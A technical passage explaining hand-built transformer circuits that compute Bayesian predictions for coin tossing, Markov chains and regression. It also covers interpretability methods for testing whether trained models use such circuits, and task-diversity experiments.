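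*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) sketches another circuit, which splits the calculation between attention and an MLP. Attention computes the share of tosses that came up heads, and the MLP, which also receives the number of tosses, adds the pseudo-counts. If the MLP is accurate, the forecasts match those of the start-token attention head.

Like the circuit for two known coins, either design also needs a component that takes logarithms before the final softmax.

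### Markov chains and the statistical induction head

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend on the current one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a chain with its own random table of transition probabilities, so the network has to estimate the table from the context. Each row of the table gives the probabilities after one particular token and is drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

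Since the rows are independent, only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token provide evidence about what comes next. Suppose there were N such occurrences and token j followed c of them. The posterior mean of j's probability is

(c + α_j) / (N + Σ α)

where α_j is the pseudo-count for token j and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If every α is 1, all possible rows are equally likely beforehand, and the formula becomes (c + 1) / (N + k) for a vocabulary of k tokens.

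Edelman and colleagues give explicit weights for a two-layer attention circuit that collects these counts. It works as follows on the sequence A B A A B A:

1. In the first layer, each position gives a very large score to the position before it and copies that token into a separate part of its own residual stream. The second position now stores B as its own token and A as its predecessor.
2. In the second layer, the query is the current token, A, and the keys are the copied predecessors. The second, fourth and fifth positions match.
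3. The values are the tokens at those positions: B, A and B. Very large scores for matches make the softmax divide the attention equally among them, so the output is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A.

The first position has no predecessor, so by default it would copy its own token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses a positional penalty to exclude it.

This circuit is the statistical induction head, which Gibson and colleagues also traced in trained transformers. It outputs c/N = 2/3, whereas the Bayesian forecast for B is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A plain induction head omits the pseudo-counts, the added 1 and 2, which are all that the prior contributes.

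The omission matters most when there is little data. If A has occurred once before, followed by B, the plain head gives B a probability of 1, so its log loss is infinite if A comes next. The Bayesian formula gives B a probability of 2/3. If the current token is new, all the scores are equal and the head returns the overall token frequencies, whereas the Bayesian formula gives every token the same probability.

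D'Angelo and colleagues add the missing pseudo-counts with a start token. Its value is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and its score exceeds a match's by ln(αV), where α is the pseudo-count per token and V is the vocabulary size. With a two-token vocabulary and α = 1, the margin is ln 2. The start token then gets a weight of 0.4 and each match gets 0.2, as in the coin example, so the forecast for B is 0.6. If nothing matches, almost all the attention goes to the start token and the forecast is uniform. The circuit agrees exactly with the Bayesian formula in the limit of infinitely large matching scores. As written, it identifies the start token by its distance from the last position, so the weights work for only one prompt length. A designer could instead mark the token with an extra coordinate.

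Even the formula is slightly inexact for the main task that Edelman and colleagues studied. They drew the first token from the chain's long-run distribution, so that token is weak evidence about the table. The difference becomes negligible in long contexts.

If the next token depends on the last k tokens, the first layer needs k heads to copy them. Exact repeats of a long context are rare, but with moderate matching scores the second layer can also use partial matches. Suppose k is 2 and each matching token adds β to the score. A full match then has a relative weight of e^(2β), a match on one token has e^β, and a position without a match has 1.

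This kind of sharing makes sense when similar contexts have similar continuations. D'Angelo and colleagues tested a prior with this property, in which the next-token probabilities after a pair of tokens vary around those after the more recent token alone. The exact posterior mean under this prior has no simple formula. They built the circuit by hand and trained only two numbers, the scores for matching each of the two tokens. It predicted about as well as fully trained transformers and better than any fixed pseudo-count they tried. The optimal scores are still unknown.

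Partial matches can also replace a start token when the rows are independent, although they then contain no information about the current row. With a matching score derived by D'Angelo and colleagues, partial matches contribute approximately the right pseudo-count on average, but they can be misleading in any single prompt. For example, if a match in A B A A B A counts four times as much as a non-match, the two non-matching positions both count toward A, and the forecast for B is 8/14, or 0.571.

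### Linear regression and ridge regression

In linear regression with one input, the unknown is a slope w. Each example is a pair (x, y), where y equals wx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The prior for w is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density is

−Σ (y_i − w x_i)² / (2σ²) − w² / (2τ²) + constant

Multiplying by −2σ² shows that the most probable slope minimises

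Σ (y_i − w x_i)² + λw², where λ = σ²/τ²

This is the objective of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large slopes to ordinary least squares. Because the log density is quadratic in w, the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is also its most probable value. Setting the derivative to zero gives

posterior mean = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + λ)

posterior variance = σ² / (Σ x_i² + λ)

With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and the examples (1, 1) and (2, 1.5), λ is 0.25, Σ x_i y_i is 4 and Σ x_i² is 5. The posterior mean is 4/5.25, or 0.762, and the posterior variance is 0.25/5.25, or 0.048. Least squares without the prior would give 4/5, or 0.8.

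With several inputs, w becomes a vector and the denominator becomes a matrix. If the rows of X are the inputs and Y contains the targets, the posterior mean is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY. To compute this, a circuit must do the equivalent of inverting a matrix.

### Gradient descent with linear attention

Gradient descent avoids the inversion by improving a guess in small steps. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that one layer of linear attention can perform one such step. Linear attention omits the softmax, so a head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and sums the results.

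Start from w = 0 and take half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Its gradient is −Σ x_i y_i, so a step with learning rate η changes the slope to η Σ x_i y_i. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

η Σ y_i (x_i x)

This is a linear attention head with x_i as key, x as query, y_i as value and η as a scaling factor. The penalty λw² does not affect the first step because its gradient is zero at w = 0.

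With a learning rate of 1/5.25, a single step in the example gives exactly the posterior mean of 0.762. But the rate needed depends on the inputs in the prompt, while η is a fixed weight. Given the examples (1, 1) and (1, 1.5), the same head would estimate a slope of 0.476, although the posterior mean is 1.111. Training can at best find a rate that works well on average.

Von Oswald and colleagues take further steps by stacking layers that change the data. Each token contains an input and its target. A layer computes the change in slope and subtracts the resulting change in each prediction from the matching target, which leaves the part of the target not yet predicted. The next layer runs the same computation on these remainders. The query token starts with a target of zero, so it ends with the negative of the prediction, and a final linear map corrects the sign. The construction keeps the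 query token out of the keys and values so that its provisional prediction is not treated as data.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the example develops as follows:

| Layers completed | Total slope so far | Remaining target at x = 1 | Remaining target at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The slope reaches 0.775 after five layers and approaches 0.8, the least-squares answer, with more layers. Like the plain induction head, this stack leaves out the prior. Von Oswald and colleagues studied noiseless data and left noise and regularisation to future work. A simple way to supply the prior, as the start token does for counting, is to add an imaginary example with input 0.5 and target 0. It adds 0.25 to Σ x_i² and nothing to Σ x_i y_i, so the stack converges to 4/5.25 = 0.762. A problem with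 d inputs needs d imaginary examples, one for each direction.

With several inputs, a single learning rate also may not suit every direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have squares that sum to 10 and 1 respectively, and the small penalty is ignored. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 gets the first weight exactly right but moves the second only a tenth of the way, while a rate of 1 gets the second right but makes the first ten times too large.

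Preconditioning solves this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix, which here would scale the first direction by 0.1 and the second by 1. A designer can include this matrix in the head's key weights, but like a stored learning rate, it only suits prompts whose inputs have the expected spread. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) investigates whether training finds such methods.

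More layers can adapt the correction to the prompt. In a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γXᵀX, where γ is a fixed number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. With γ = 0.07, the multipliers in the example are 0.3 and 0.93, so the sums of squares fall from 10 and 1 to 0.90 and 0.86, which are close enough for one learning rate to suit both directions.

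These circuits need each token to contain both an input and its target. If the two are separate tokens, an earlier attention layer has to combine them, much as the first layer of an induction head stores each token with its predecessor. An MLP before the attention layer can replace the inputs with nonlinear features, which lets the same circuit fit curves. Researchers dispute whether trained models contain the gradient-descent weights. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a faster method that uses more information about the curvature of the loss.

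### Circuits that store the weights explicitly

The linear attention circuit doesn't need to store the estimated slope at any position. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) instead build circuits that write the estimate into the residual stream and revise it one example at a time. They first show that a transformer layer can copy entries between positions, multiply, divide or apply a linear map. They then chain these operations to build the circuits.

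In a gradient step, attention copies the input x_i to the position of its target y_i. The following layers compute the prediction w·x_i from the current weights w, subtract y_i, and multiply the error by x_i. They then add the gradient of the ridge penalty and use the result to update w. Attention copies the new w to the query's position, where another layer multiplies it by the query input. Each step takes a constant number of layers and requires a residual stream with width proportional to d, the dimension of x_i.

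Their second circuit computes the ridge solution directly. It uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix when one example is added. With one input, if r is the current value of 1/(Σ x_i² + λ), a new input x changes it to

r − (r x)² / (1 + r x²)

The calculation starts from 1/λ, which is 4 in the example:

| Examples included | r | Σ x_i y_i | Posterior mean | Posterior variance (0.25r) |
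|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 1.5) | 0.190 | 4 | 0.762 | 0.048 |

The result is exact for any number of inputs, but the circuit has to store a d × d matrix, so the residual stream must grow in proportion to d². The circuit also needs another group of layers for every example. A linear attention layer, by contrast, uses all the examples at once, but the estimate may take many layers to converge.

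The Sherman–Morrison circuit also provides the posterior variance with almost no extra computation, because the variance is r times the noise variance. The gradient-descent circuits estimate only the mean.

### Is the posterior mean enough?

If a circuit returns the posterior mean but represents no uncertainty, whether it performs Bayesian inference depends partly on the task. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. If squared error is the training loss, a circuit that outputs the mean makes the best possible predictions, and representing uncertainty would not improve them. The circuit also balances the prior against the data exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

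A coin's next toss has only two possible outcomes, so a forecast of 0.6 for heads specifies the entire posterior predictive distribution.

However, an engineer who adds a penalty to least squares and chooses λ by trial and error may also get a mean of 0.762, without any Bayesian reasoning. The mean depends on the noise variance and the prior variance only through their ratio, λ, so a circuit that computes only the mean gives the same output whenever the data and the ratio are the same, even if the posterior variance differs. For example, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 4, λ is still 0.25 and the mean is still 0.762, but the posterior variance is 0.190 instead of 0.048.

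The mean alone is also not enough to update a belief. Under the uniform prior, the forecast for heads is 0.6 after two heads in three tosses, and also after eight heads in 13. One more head raises it to 0.667 in the first case and to 0.625 in the second. The start-token head gets both updates right because it recomputes the forecast from all the tosses each time. Its attention weight on the start token reflects how much data there is (0.4 after three tosses and 0.133 after 13), but its output is 0.6 in both cases, so later components cannot use it to distinguish them.

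Still, a series of forecasts reveals the uncertainty about the coin's bias. After heads, heads, tails, the attention head assigns two more heads a probability of 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4. If the bias were known to be 0.6, the probability would be 0.36. The difference of 0.04 is the posterior variance of the bias. Aswadi and colleagues use this principle to infer posteriors from sampled continuations. For coins with a uniformly distributed bias, they extended each prompt by 450 simulated tosses and repeated this 1,000 times. If the predictor is Bayesian, the share of heads in such a long continuation is approximately a random draw from the posterior.

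This method does not work for a regression circuit that outputs a single number, because there is no distribution to sample from. Feeding the circuit further examples and measuring how far each one moves the estimate would reveal the 5.25 in the denominator but not the noise variance, and the posterior variance requires both. The start-token head therefore computes the full posterior predictive, while the regression circuit computes only a Bayesian point estimate. Agarwal and colleagues' definition of Bayesian inference requires the posterior predictive over latent task variables, so only the coin circuit meets it.

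### Predicting a full distribution

In the regression example, the posterior predictive for a new input x is Gaussian, with mean 0.762x and variance 0.25 + 0.048x². The 0.25 is the noise variance, and the 0.048x² comes from uncertainty about the slope. At x = 2, the mean is 1.524 and the variance is 0.440. A circuit that treated 0.762 as the true slope would use a variance of 0.25 and calculate a 2.5% probability that y exceeds 2.5, when the correct figure is 7.1%.

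To output the full distribution, a circuit needs the noise variance, which can be a constant in its weights, and the posterior variance. The Sherman–Morrison circuit already has r, the main ingredient of the posterior variance, while a gradient-descent circuit needs additional heads to compute it. The circuit then has to turn the mean m and the predictive variance s² into probabilities. One option is to divide the possible outputs into narrow bins, as Agarwal and colleagues do with 41 bins between −5 and 5. Up to a shared constant, the logit for a bin centred on c should be

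c (m/s²) − c² / (2s²)

An MLP therefore only has to compute m/s² and 1/s², which are 3.459 and 2.270 at x = 2. For each bin, the final linear map can multiply them by c and −c²/2 and add the products. The softmax then normalizes the results across bins into probabilities.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* describes prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained entirely on artificial datasets to predict full distributions. For each dataset, the researchers draw a function from a chosen prior, generate examples from it and hide some of the targets. The network uses the remaining examples to predict a distribution for each hidden target, and is trained with log loss. The method requires only a prior that can be sampled.

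The networks also use bins, with boundaries that make every bin equally probable under the prior. For unbounded targets, half a bell curve replaces the bin at each end. With enough bins, this format can approximate as closely as desired any distribution whose density is continuous almost everywhere.

The researchers first tested the approach on Gaussian processes, priors over functions whose posterior predictive can be computed exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the approximation improved with more training datasets. They then made properties such as the smoothness of the functions uncertain, which rules out an exact solution. The network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than the one that picks the best setting of these properties, and at least 1,000 times faster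 than the one that samples many settings.

A prior-data fitted network learns to map a dataset directly to a predictive distribution, "without ever instantiating the posterior". It has no positional encodings, so the order of the examples cannot affect its predictions. Softmax averages over the examples would again not encode the number of examples, but the query could supply that count by also attending to itself, much as the start token does in the coin example.

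## How to test whether a trained model uses such a circuit

Each hand-built circuit is a hypothesis about what training might produce. To test it, researchers need situations in which the circuit and its alternatives give clearly different results, and ordinary prompts often don't provide them. After heads, heads, tails, the posterior over the two known coins gives heads a probability of 0.635, while Laplace's counting rule gives 0.600. After heads, tails, tails, the two predictions are 0.389 and 0.400. If a network trained on the two coins used the counting rule, its expected loss after heads, heads, tails would be only 0.003 above the Bayesian minimum. An imperfectly trained Bayesian network could easily exceed the minimum by more than that.

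### Comparing predictions on unusual prompts

After 100 heads in a row, the two-coin forecast stays at about 0.80, while the counting rule reaches 0.99. But the two coins produce such a run only about once in ten billion attempts, so a model that gets this prompt wrong could still use a Bayesian circuit on ordinary prompts.

The best test prompts occur in training and make the two rules give different forecasts. About one in 760 sequences of 32 tosses contains exactly 18 heads, which leaves the evidence almost balanced between the coins. The two-coin forecast is then 0.565, close to the counting rule's 0.559. With 17 heads, the forecasts are much further apart, at 0.354 and 0.529.

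Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with four predictors. Two identify which stored training chain produced the sequence, and two estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. Each pair has one version that uses single-token frequencies and one that uses neighbouring tokens. The comparison covered both training chains and new chains, because predictors that rely on stored chains do badly on new ones. Some networks still resembled two predictors at once. With many training chains, both single-token predictors gave nearly uniform forecasts, so a network close to one was also close to the other.

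This method can only rank the predictors that researchers include. It also cannot distinguish between circuits that compute the same function, such as the two-coin circuit and a network that maps the numbers of heads and tails directly to the same forecasts. Sampling continuations to recover an implied posterior, as Aswadi and colleagues do, gives a fuller description of behaviour but cannot distinguish between such circuits either.

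### Probing activations

A probe tests whether the posterior is readable from the activations. Researchers train a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the posterior from the residual stream, and then test it on new prompts.

The probe can succeed by reading something that correlates with the posterior. Longer prompts usually leave less doubt about the coin, for example, so a probe for uncertainty might only read the position of the latest token. Researchers can check for this by using prompts of a single length. But at any fixed length, the log-odds are a linear function of the share of heads. An untrained transformer with small random weights attends almost equally to all positions, so its attention output already contains that share, and a probe may recover the log-odds from it. Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained network and test the probe at prompt lengths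 it was not trained on.

Output entropy, the uncertainty of the forecast, can mislead in a similar way. With two coins, a probe on a late layer may only be reading the forecast the network is about to give. With coin C added, the forecast alone can't distinguish certainty about C from an even split between A and B, because both give 0.55. A probe that tells these states apart must use other information, though this could still be the counts.

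### Comparing weights and attention patterns

Researchers can also look for the construction in the network's weights. Different weights can implement the same circuit, so researchers should compare quantities that affect the computation, such as the product of a head's query and key matrices, rather than the individual matrices.

If many weights closely matched a specific construction, that would be strong evidence that the model uses it, since few other circuits would have those weights. For instance, Coppola's converse theorem requires the MLP to add two incoming log-odds with weights of exactly one and no bias. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a head that averages the tosses can work as well as one that averages their log-likelihoods.

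Attention patterns show which positions a head attends to on real prompts. Gibson and colleagues measured how much a layer attends to the previous token and the effective number of positions over which it spreads its attention. The second measure can distinguish broad pooling from the focused retrieval of an induction head, but not the two-coin circuit from the counting circuit, because both attend equally to all tosses. Neither weights nor attention patterns show whether later components use what the head writes.

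### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a model's predictions depend on a component by replacing that component's output. Setting the output to zero can give later layers inputs they would never otherwise receive, so researchers often replace it with the component's average output over many prompts.

With this substitution, the two-coin circuit would forecast about 0.54 after any three tosses, and the counting circuit would forecast 0.53. Both would stop responding to the tosses, so the ablation would show that the forecast depends on the head, but it wouldn't show what the head computes.

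An ablation with little effect is also ambiguous, because several components may do the same work in parallel, or a backup component may contribute more when another is missing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how pretrained language models use examples to assign invented labels to sentences. It measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). In one model, removing any one of the heads that retrieve labels lowered this difference by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty of them together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Researchers should therefore also remove components in groups, or hold later components at their original outputs so that they cannot compensate.

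### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Suppose we insert the attention output from a run on tails, tails, tails into a run on heads, heads, tails. If the forecast falls from 0.635 to 0.311, the correct value for three tails, this output carries the evidence that the forecast depends on.

A patch that covers too much of the network will succeed whichever circuit the model uses. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then copied the keys and values at every label position, in every layer, into a run on the original prompt. This reproduced the full effect of the swap, 7.18 nats in one model. But as they point out, it would do so in any transformer, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. To learn where the model stores the labels, they had to patch particular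 layers, and patch keys and values separately.

Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. In the two-coin circuit, the patched attention output should have its full effect on the forecast if it reaches only the MLP, and no effect if it reaches only the final linear map.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether changing an internal variable has the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as the log-odds of coin A, and the part of the network that supposedly stores it. They run both the algorithm and the network on a base prompt and a source prompt. Then they replace the variable's base value with its source value in each, and compare the algorithm's output with the network's.

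If the network stores the variable along a single direction u of length one, the edit is

new h = h + (u·h′ − u·h) u

where h is the activation from the base prompt and h′ the one from the source prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general version that can exchange several directions at once. Researchers often find these directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a linear map until the edits produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

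The usual score is the share of edits after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this score as a graded measure of faithfulness. For coins, it is too coarse if the answer is only the more likely outcome, so the test has to compare probabilities. When one head becomes a tail, the two-coin forecast falls from 0.635 to 0.389 and the counting forecast from 0.600 to 0.400. The more likely outcome changes from heads to tails in both cases, so a counting circuit would get a perfect score when tested as an implementation of the two-coin posterior.

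### Changing one head to a tail

Suppose the network reads heads, heads, tails and researchers replace the second toss's value vector with the one from a run on heads, tails, tails. In the two-coin circuit, each intermediate quantity should change by a known amount:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Second toss's log-likelihoods for A and B | −0.223, −1.204 | −1.609, −0.357 |
| Average evidence for A over B | 0.236 | −0.508 |
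| Log-odds of A | 0.709 | −1.525 |
| Posterior for A | 0.670 | 0.179 |
| Forecast for heads | 0.635 | 0.389 |

The log-odds fall by 2.234, because the edit removes 0.981 in favour of A and adds 1.253 against it. The fall is the same wherever the changed token is and however long the prompt is, although the average evidence changes less in longer prompts. In a prompt of 32 tosses, the average falls by 0.070, and the MLP has to multiply this by 32. If the network's log-odds fell by only 0.209, the network would be multiplying by three regardless of length.

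In the counting circuit, the same edit changes one value from 1 to 0. After n tosses, each toss has an attention weight of 1/(n + 2), so the forecast falls by that amount.

Another rival is a heuristic that copies from the nearest example. Coin tosses have no inputs to compare, so the nearest example is simply the latest toss. The best forecast from this toss alone is 0.664 after heads and 0.411 after tails. The three rules predict the following changes:

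| Edit | Two-coin posterior | Counting rule | Latest toss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails: change the second toss | 0.635 → 0.389 | 0.600 → 0.400 | 0.411 → 0.411 |
| Heads, tails, heads: change the third toss | 0.635 → 0.389 | 0.600 → 0.400 | 0.664 → 0.411 |
| Heads, tails, tails: change the first toss | 0.389 → 0.311 | 0.400 → 0.200 | 0.411 → 0.411 |
| 18 heads in 32 tosses: change an earlier head | 0.565 → 0.354 | 0.559 → 0.529 | no change |

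Equal steps in log-odds change the forecast less as the posterior approaches certainty, whereas in three-toss prompts the counting rule's forecast falls by 0.2 with each edit. The third edit is therefore much more informative than the first.

A network that counts tosses and looks up the two-coin forecast would pass all four tests. Changing the prior can help show what an internal variable contains. Suppose each prompt starts with a token that indicates whether the coins are equally likely or coin B has a prior probability of 0.9. After heads, heads, tails, the forecast is 0.635 with the equal prior and 0.392 with the 0.9 prior. Researchers can then copy the candidate variable's value from the equal-prior run into the 0.9-prior run. If the variable contains only counts or summed evidence, the forecast will stay at 0.392, because the tosses are the same in both runs. If it contains the posterior,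 the forecast will rise to 0.635.

But the forecast would also rise to 0.635 if the variable contained the forecast itself rather than the posterior. Ruling this out requires a task in which the posterior affects more than one prediction. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) uses such a task. Each sequence contains a two-valued cause and two effects in random order, and each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability. After one effect, the next token can be either the cause or the other effect, so the posterior over the cause should affect both predictions.

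If effects match their cause 80% of the time, then after one observed effect the matching cause has a probability of 0.8. The probability that a second effect matches the first is 0.68. An intervention that adds an equal unit of evidence should raise these probabilities to 0.941 and 0.765. Mohammadpour and Franke added and subtracted such units along one direction of the residual stream in 45 tiny transformers. The predictions for the cause and the second effect moved together approximately according to Bayes' rule, though each unit shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than the ideal amount. This is better evidence that the models represent a posterior than a change in one prediction would be, because a single edit has to produce the right relation between two predictions.

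### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

An edit can create a state that the network never reaches by itself. Suppose researchers overwrite the posterior for coin A with 0.179 but leave coin B's at 0.330, so the two sum to 0.509. After normalisation, the two-coin circuit forecasts heads with probability 0.476 instead of 0.389, the correct forecast when coin A's posterior is 0.179, so a circuit that does use the posterior would appear to fail the test.

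Grant and colleagues found that common interventions, including distributed alignment search, often move activations outside their natural distribution. Some of these changes are harmless because they do not affect later layers' computations. Others activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these pathways can still produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual activations. Liu and Chen switched them off to determine which successful interventions depended on them. They ran distributed alignment search on these models in a task that required choosing between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the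 search's successful interventions relied mainly on the planted pathways.

It is unclear how common this is in unmodified models. Liu and Chen looked for it by restricting later neurons to their ranges in natural runs with the same output and measuring how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so on one grammar task, but only when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to contain the real mechanism. The check is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

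A search that is too flexible can also create a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. Researchers should therefore restrict the map, for example to linear functions, and repeat the whole search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores equally well, the match comes from the search.

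### Further controls

If a direction stores the posterior, adding a vector along it should change the forecast much more than adding a random vector of the same magnitude. This test is easy to pass because a random direction barely overlaps with most directions the network uses. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 0.03. A more demanding comparison is a direction that encodes another property of the prompt, such as its length.

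Even a direction that passes this control may not drive the predictions. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) removed an uncertainty-related direction from one language model. This disrupted the model's internal geometry, while removing random directions did not, but it did not reduce the model's Bayesian-like behaviour to a comparable degree.

Researchers should also make changes that are irrelevant to the algorithm. Gao and Gao replaced a sentence in a prompt with one from the other class, which lowered the original answer's advantage by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the advantage by only 0.08 nats. For coins, the equivalent control replaces a head's activation with one from a head in another prompt.

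New prompts and tasks test whether an explanation generalises. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for each head's attention on prompts with twelve examples. It predicted attention fairly well on prompts with one example per class, with median errors of 0.07 in one model and 0.04 in another. With eighteen examples, the errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 they had set. Mohammadpour and Franke withheld some combinations of tokens from training. On these combinations, the networks' log-odds were about right after one effect but too low after two that agreed.

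Researchers can also train a second network with a different prior. If 90% of its training sequences come from coin A, the Bayesian forecast after heads, heads, tails rises to 0.774. Changing a head to a tail should still lower the log-odds by 2.234, because the prior affects only the starting log-odds.

### Signatures of the candidate circuits

| Candidate circuit | Attention pattern | Activations | Effect of an intervention |
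|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior over two known coins | Equal weight on every toss | Log-odds of the coins at the latest position | Changing a head to a tail lowers the log-odds by 2.234 at any position and length |
| Counting with a start token | Equal weight on every toss, and 2/(n + 2) on the start token after n tosses | Forecast under the uniform prior, but no posterior over known coins | The same change lowers the forecast by 1/(n + 2) |
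| Latest-toss heuristic | All weight on the latest toss | Identity of the latest toss | Only changing the latest toss has an effect |
| Recognition of a stored Markov chain | Previous token in the first layer, broad pooling in the second | A pooled vector that identifies the chain | Moving the pooled vector to another prompt makes the network predict with the source prompt's chain |
| Statistical induction head without a start token | Previous token in the first layer, positions that follow earlier copies of the current token in the second | Each position stores the token before it | Changing the value at one of N matches moves the forecast by 1/N, while changing other values has no effect |
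| Gradient descent with linear attention | Scores proportional to the dot product of the inputs, with no softmax | Remaining targets, updated at each layer | In a one-layer circuit with one input, changing an example's target by δ moves the prediction by ηδ times the product of its input and the query input |
| Belief propagation | Each head retrieves one neighbour's belief | One belief per node | A change in a neighbour's log-odds shifts the node's log-odds by the same amount in the next layer |
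| Label lookup | From the query to the labels of examples in the same class | Each label position stores the label and the class of its example | Replacing an example's sentence has an effect only if its class changes |

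## Predictions compared with Bayesian predictions

When researchers generate the training data themselves, the predictions of small transformers often come close to the exact Bayesian predictions. But researchers usually draw a limited list of training tasks from a broader distribution, which leaves two possible priors for the comparison, the list and the broader distribution.

### Two predictors for linear regression

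In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs. They drew a fixed list of M regression vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution. For each training sequence, they picked one vector from the list and generated 16 examples with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. The transformer had to predict each target from the examples before it, with squared error as the training loss. It therefore saw new examples throughout training but only M different tasks, and this number M is the task diversity.

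The first reference predictor uses the list as its prior. It averages the M stored vectors, and the weight of vector w_i is proportional to

exp(−Σ (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / (2σ²))

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. This is the posterior over a finite set of hypotheses, applied to regression. The second predictor uses the Gaussian distribution as its prior, which makes it ridge regression with λ = 0.25. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the two the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor.

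Suppose there is one input and the training list contains only the slopes 0.5 and 1. After the examples (1, 1) and (2, 1.5), the squared errors sum to 0.5 for the slope 0.5 and 0.25 for the slope 1. Their posterior probabilities are 0.378 and 0.622, so the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.811. Ridge regression gives 0.762. The estimates are close here, but they diverge on a new task whose slope is not in the list. If the true slope is 0.7, then with enough examples the memorising predictor converges to 0.5, the nearer listed slope, while ridge regression converges to 0.7.

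### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. They became much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but worse on the training tasks.

This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues looked for a sharper boundary by giving the networks more training sequences without adding any tasks. They increased the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024 sequences, and in another experiment doubled the number of training steps. The extra sequences brought networks closer to the memorising predictor up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

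A network above the threshold is not Bayesian with respect to its training prior. The training sequences came from a list of M equally likely vectors, so the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The network's loss on the training tasks was higher. Its predictions matched those of a Bayesian predictor with a Gaussian prior, although almost none of the vectors possible under that prior occurred in training.

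This comparison is informative because the two predictors still differ substantially at 32,768 tasks. In eight dimensions, that many vectors are still far apart. The nearest vector on the list is about 0.9 away from a typical new one, while ridge regression typically has an error of about 0.5 after 15 examples. The memorising predictor is therefore much worse on new tasks with this many training tasks, as the experiments confirmed.

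Longer training did not move the threshold for the small network, which Raventós and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, four times as long as usual. The usual training, at the standard batch size, already included 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks. With few tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later turned back towards the memorising predictor. The step at which they turned back grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 40%. Above 1,024 tasks, the networks did not turn back during the training runs. Raventós and colleagues take this abrupt change as evidence for a real difference in how the networks learn, but acknowledge that their runs were finite and used a decaying learning rate.

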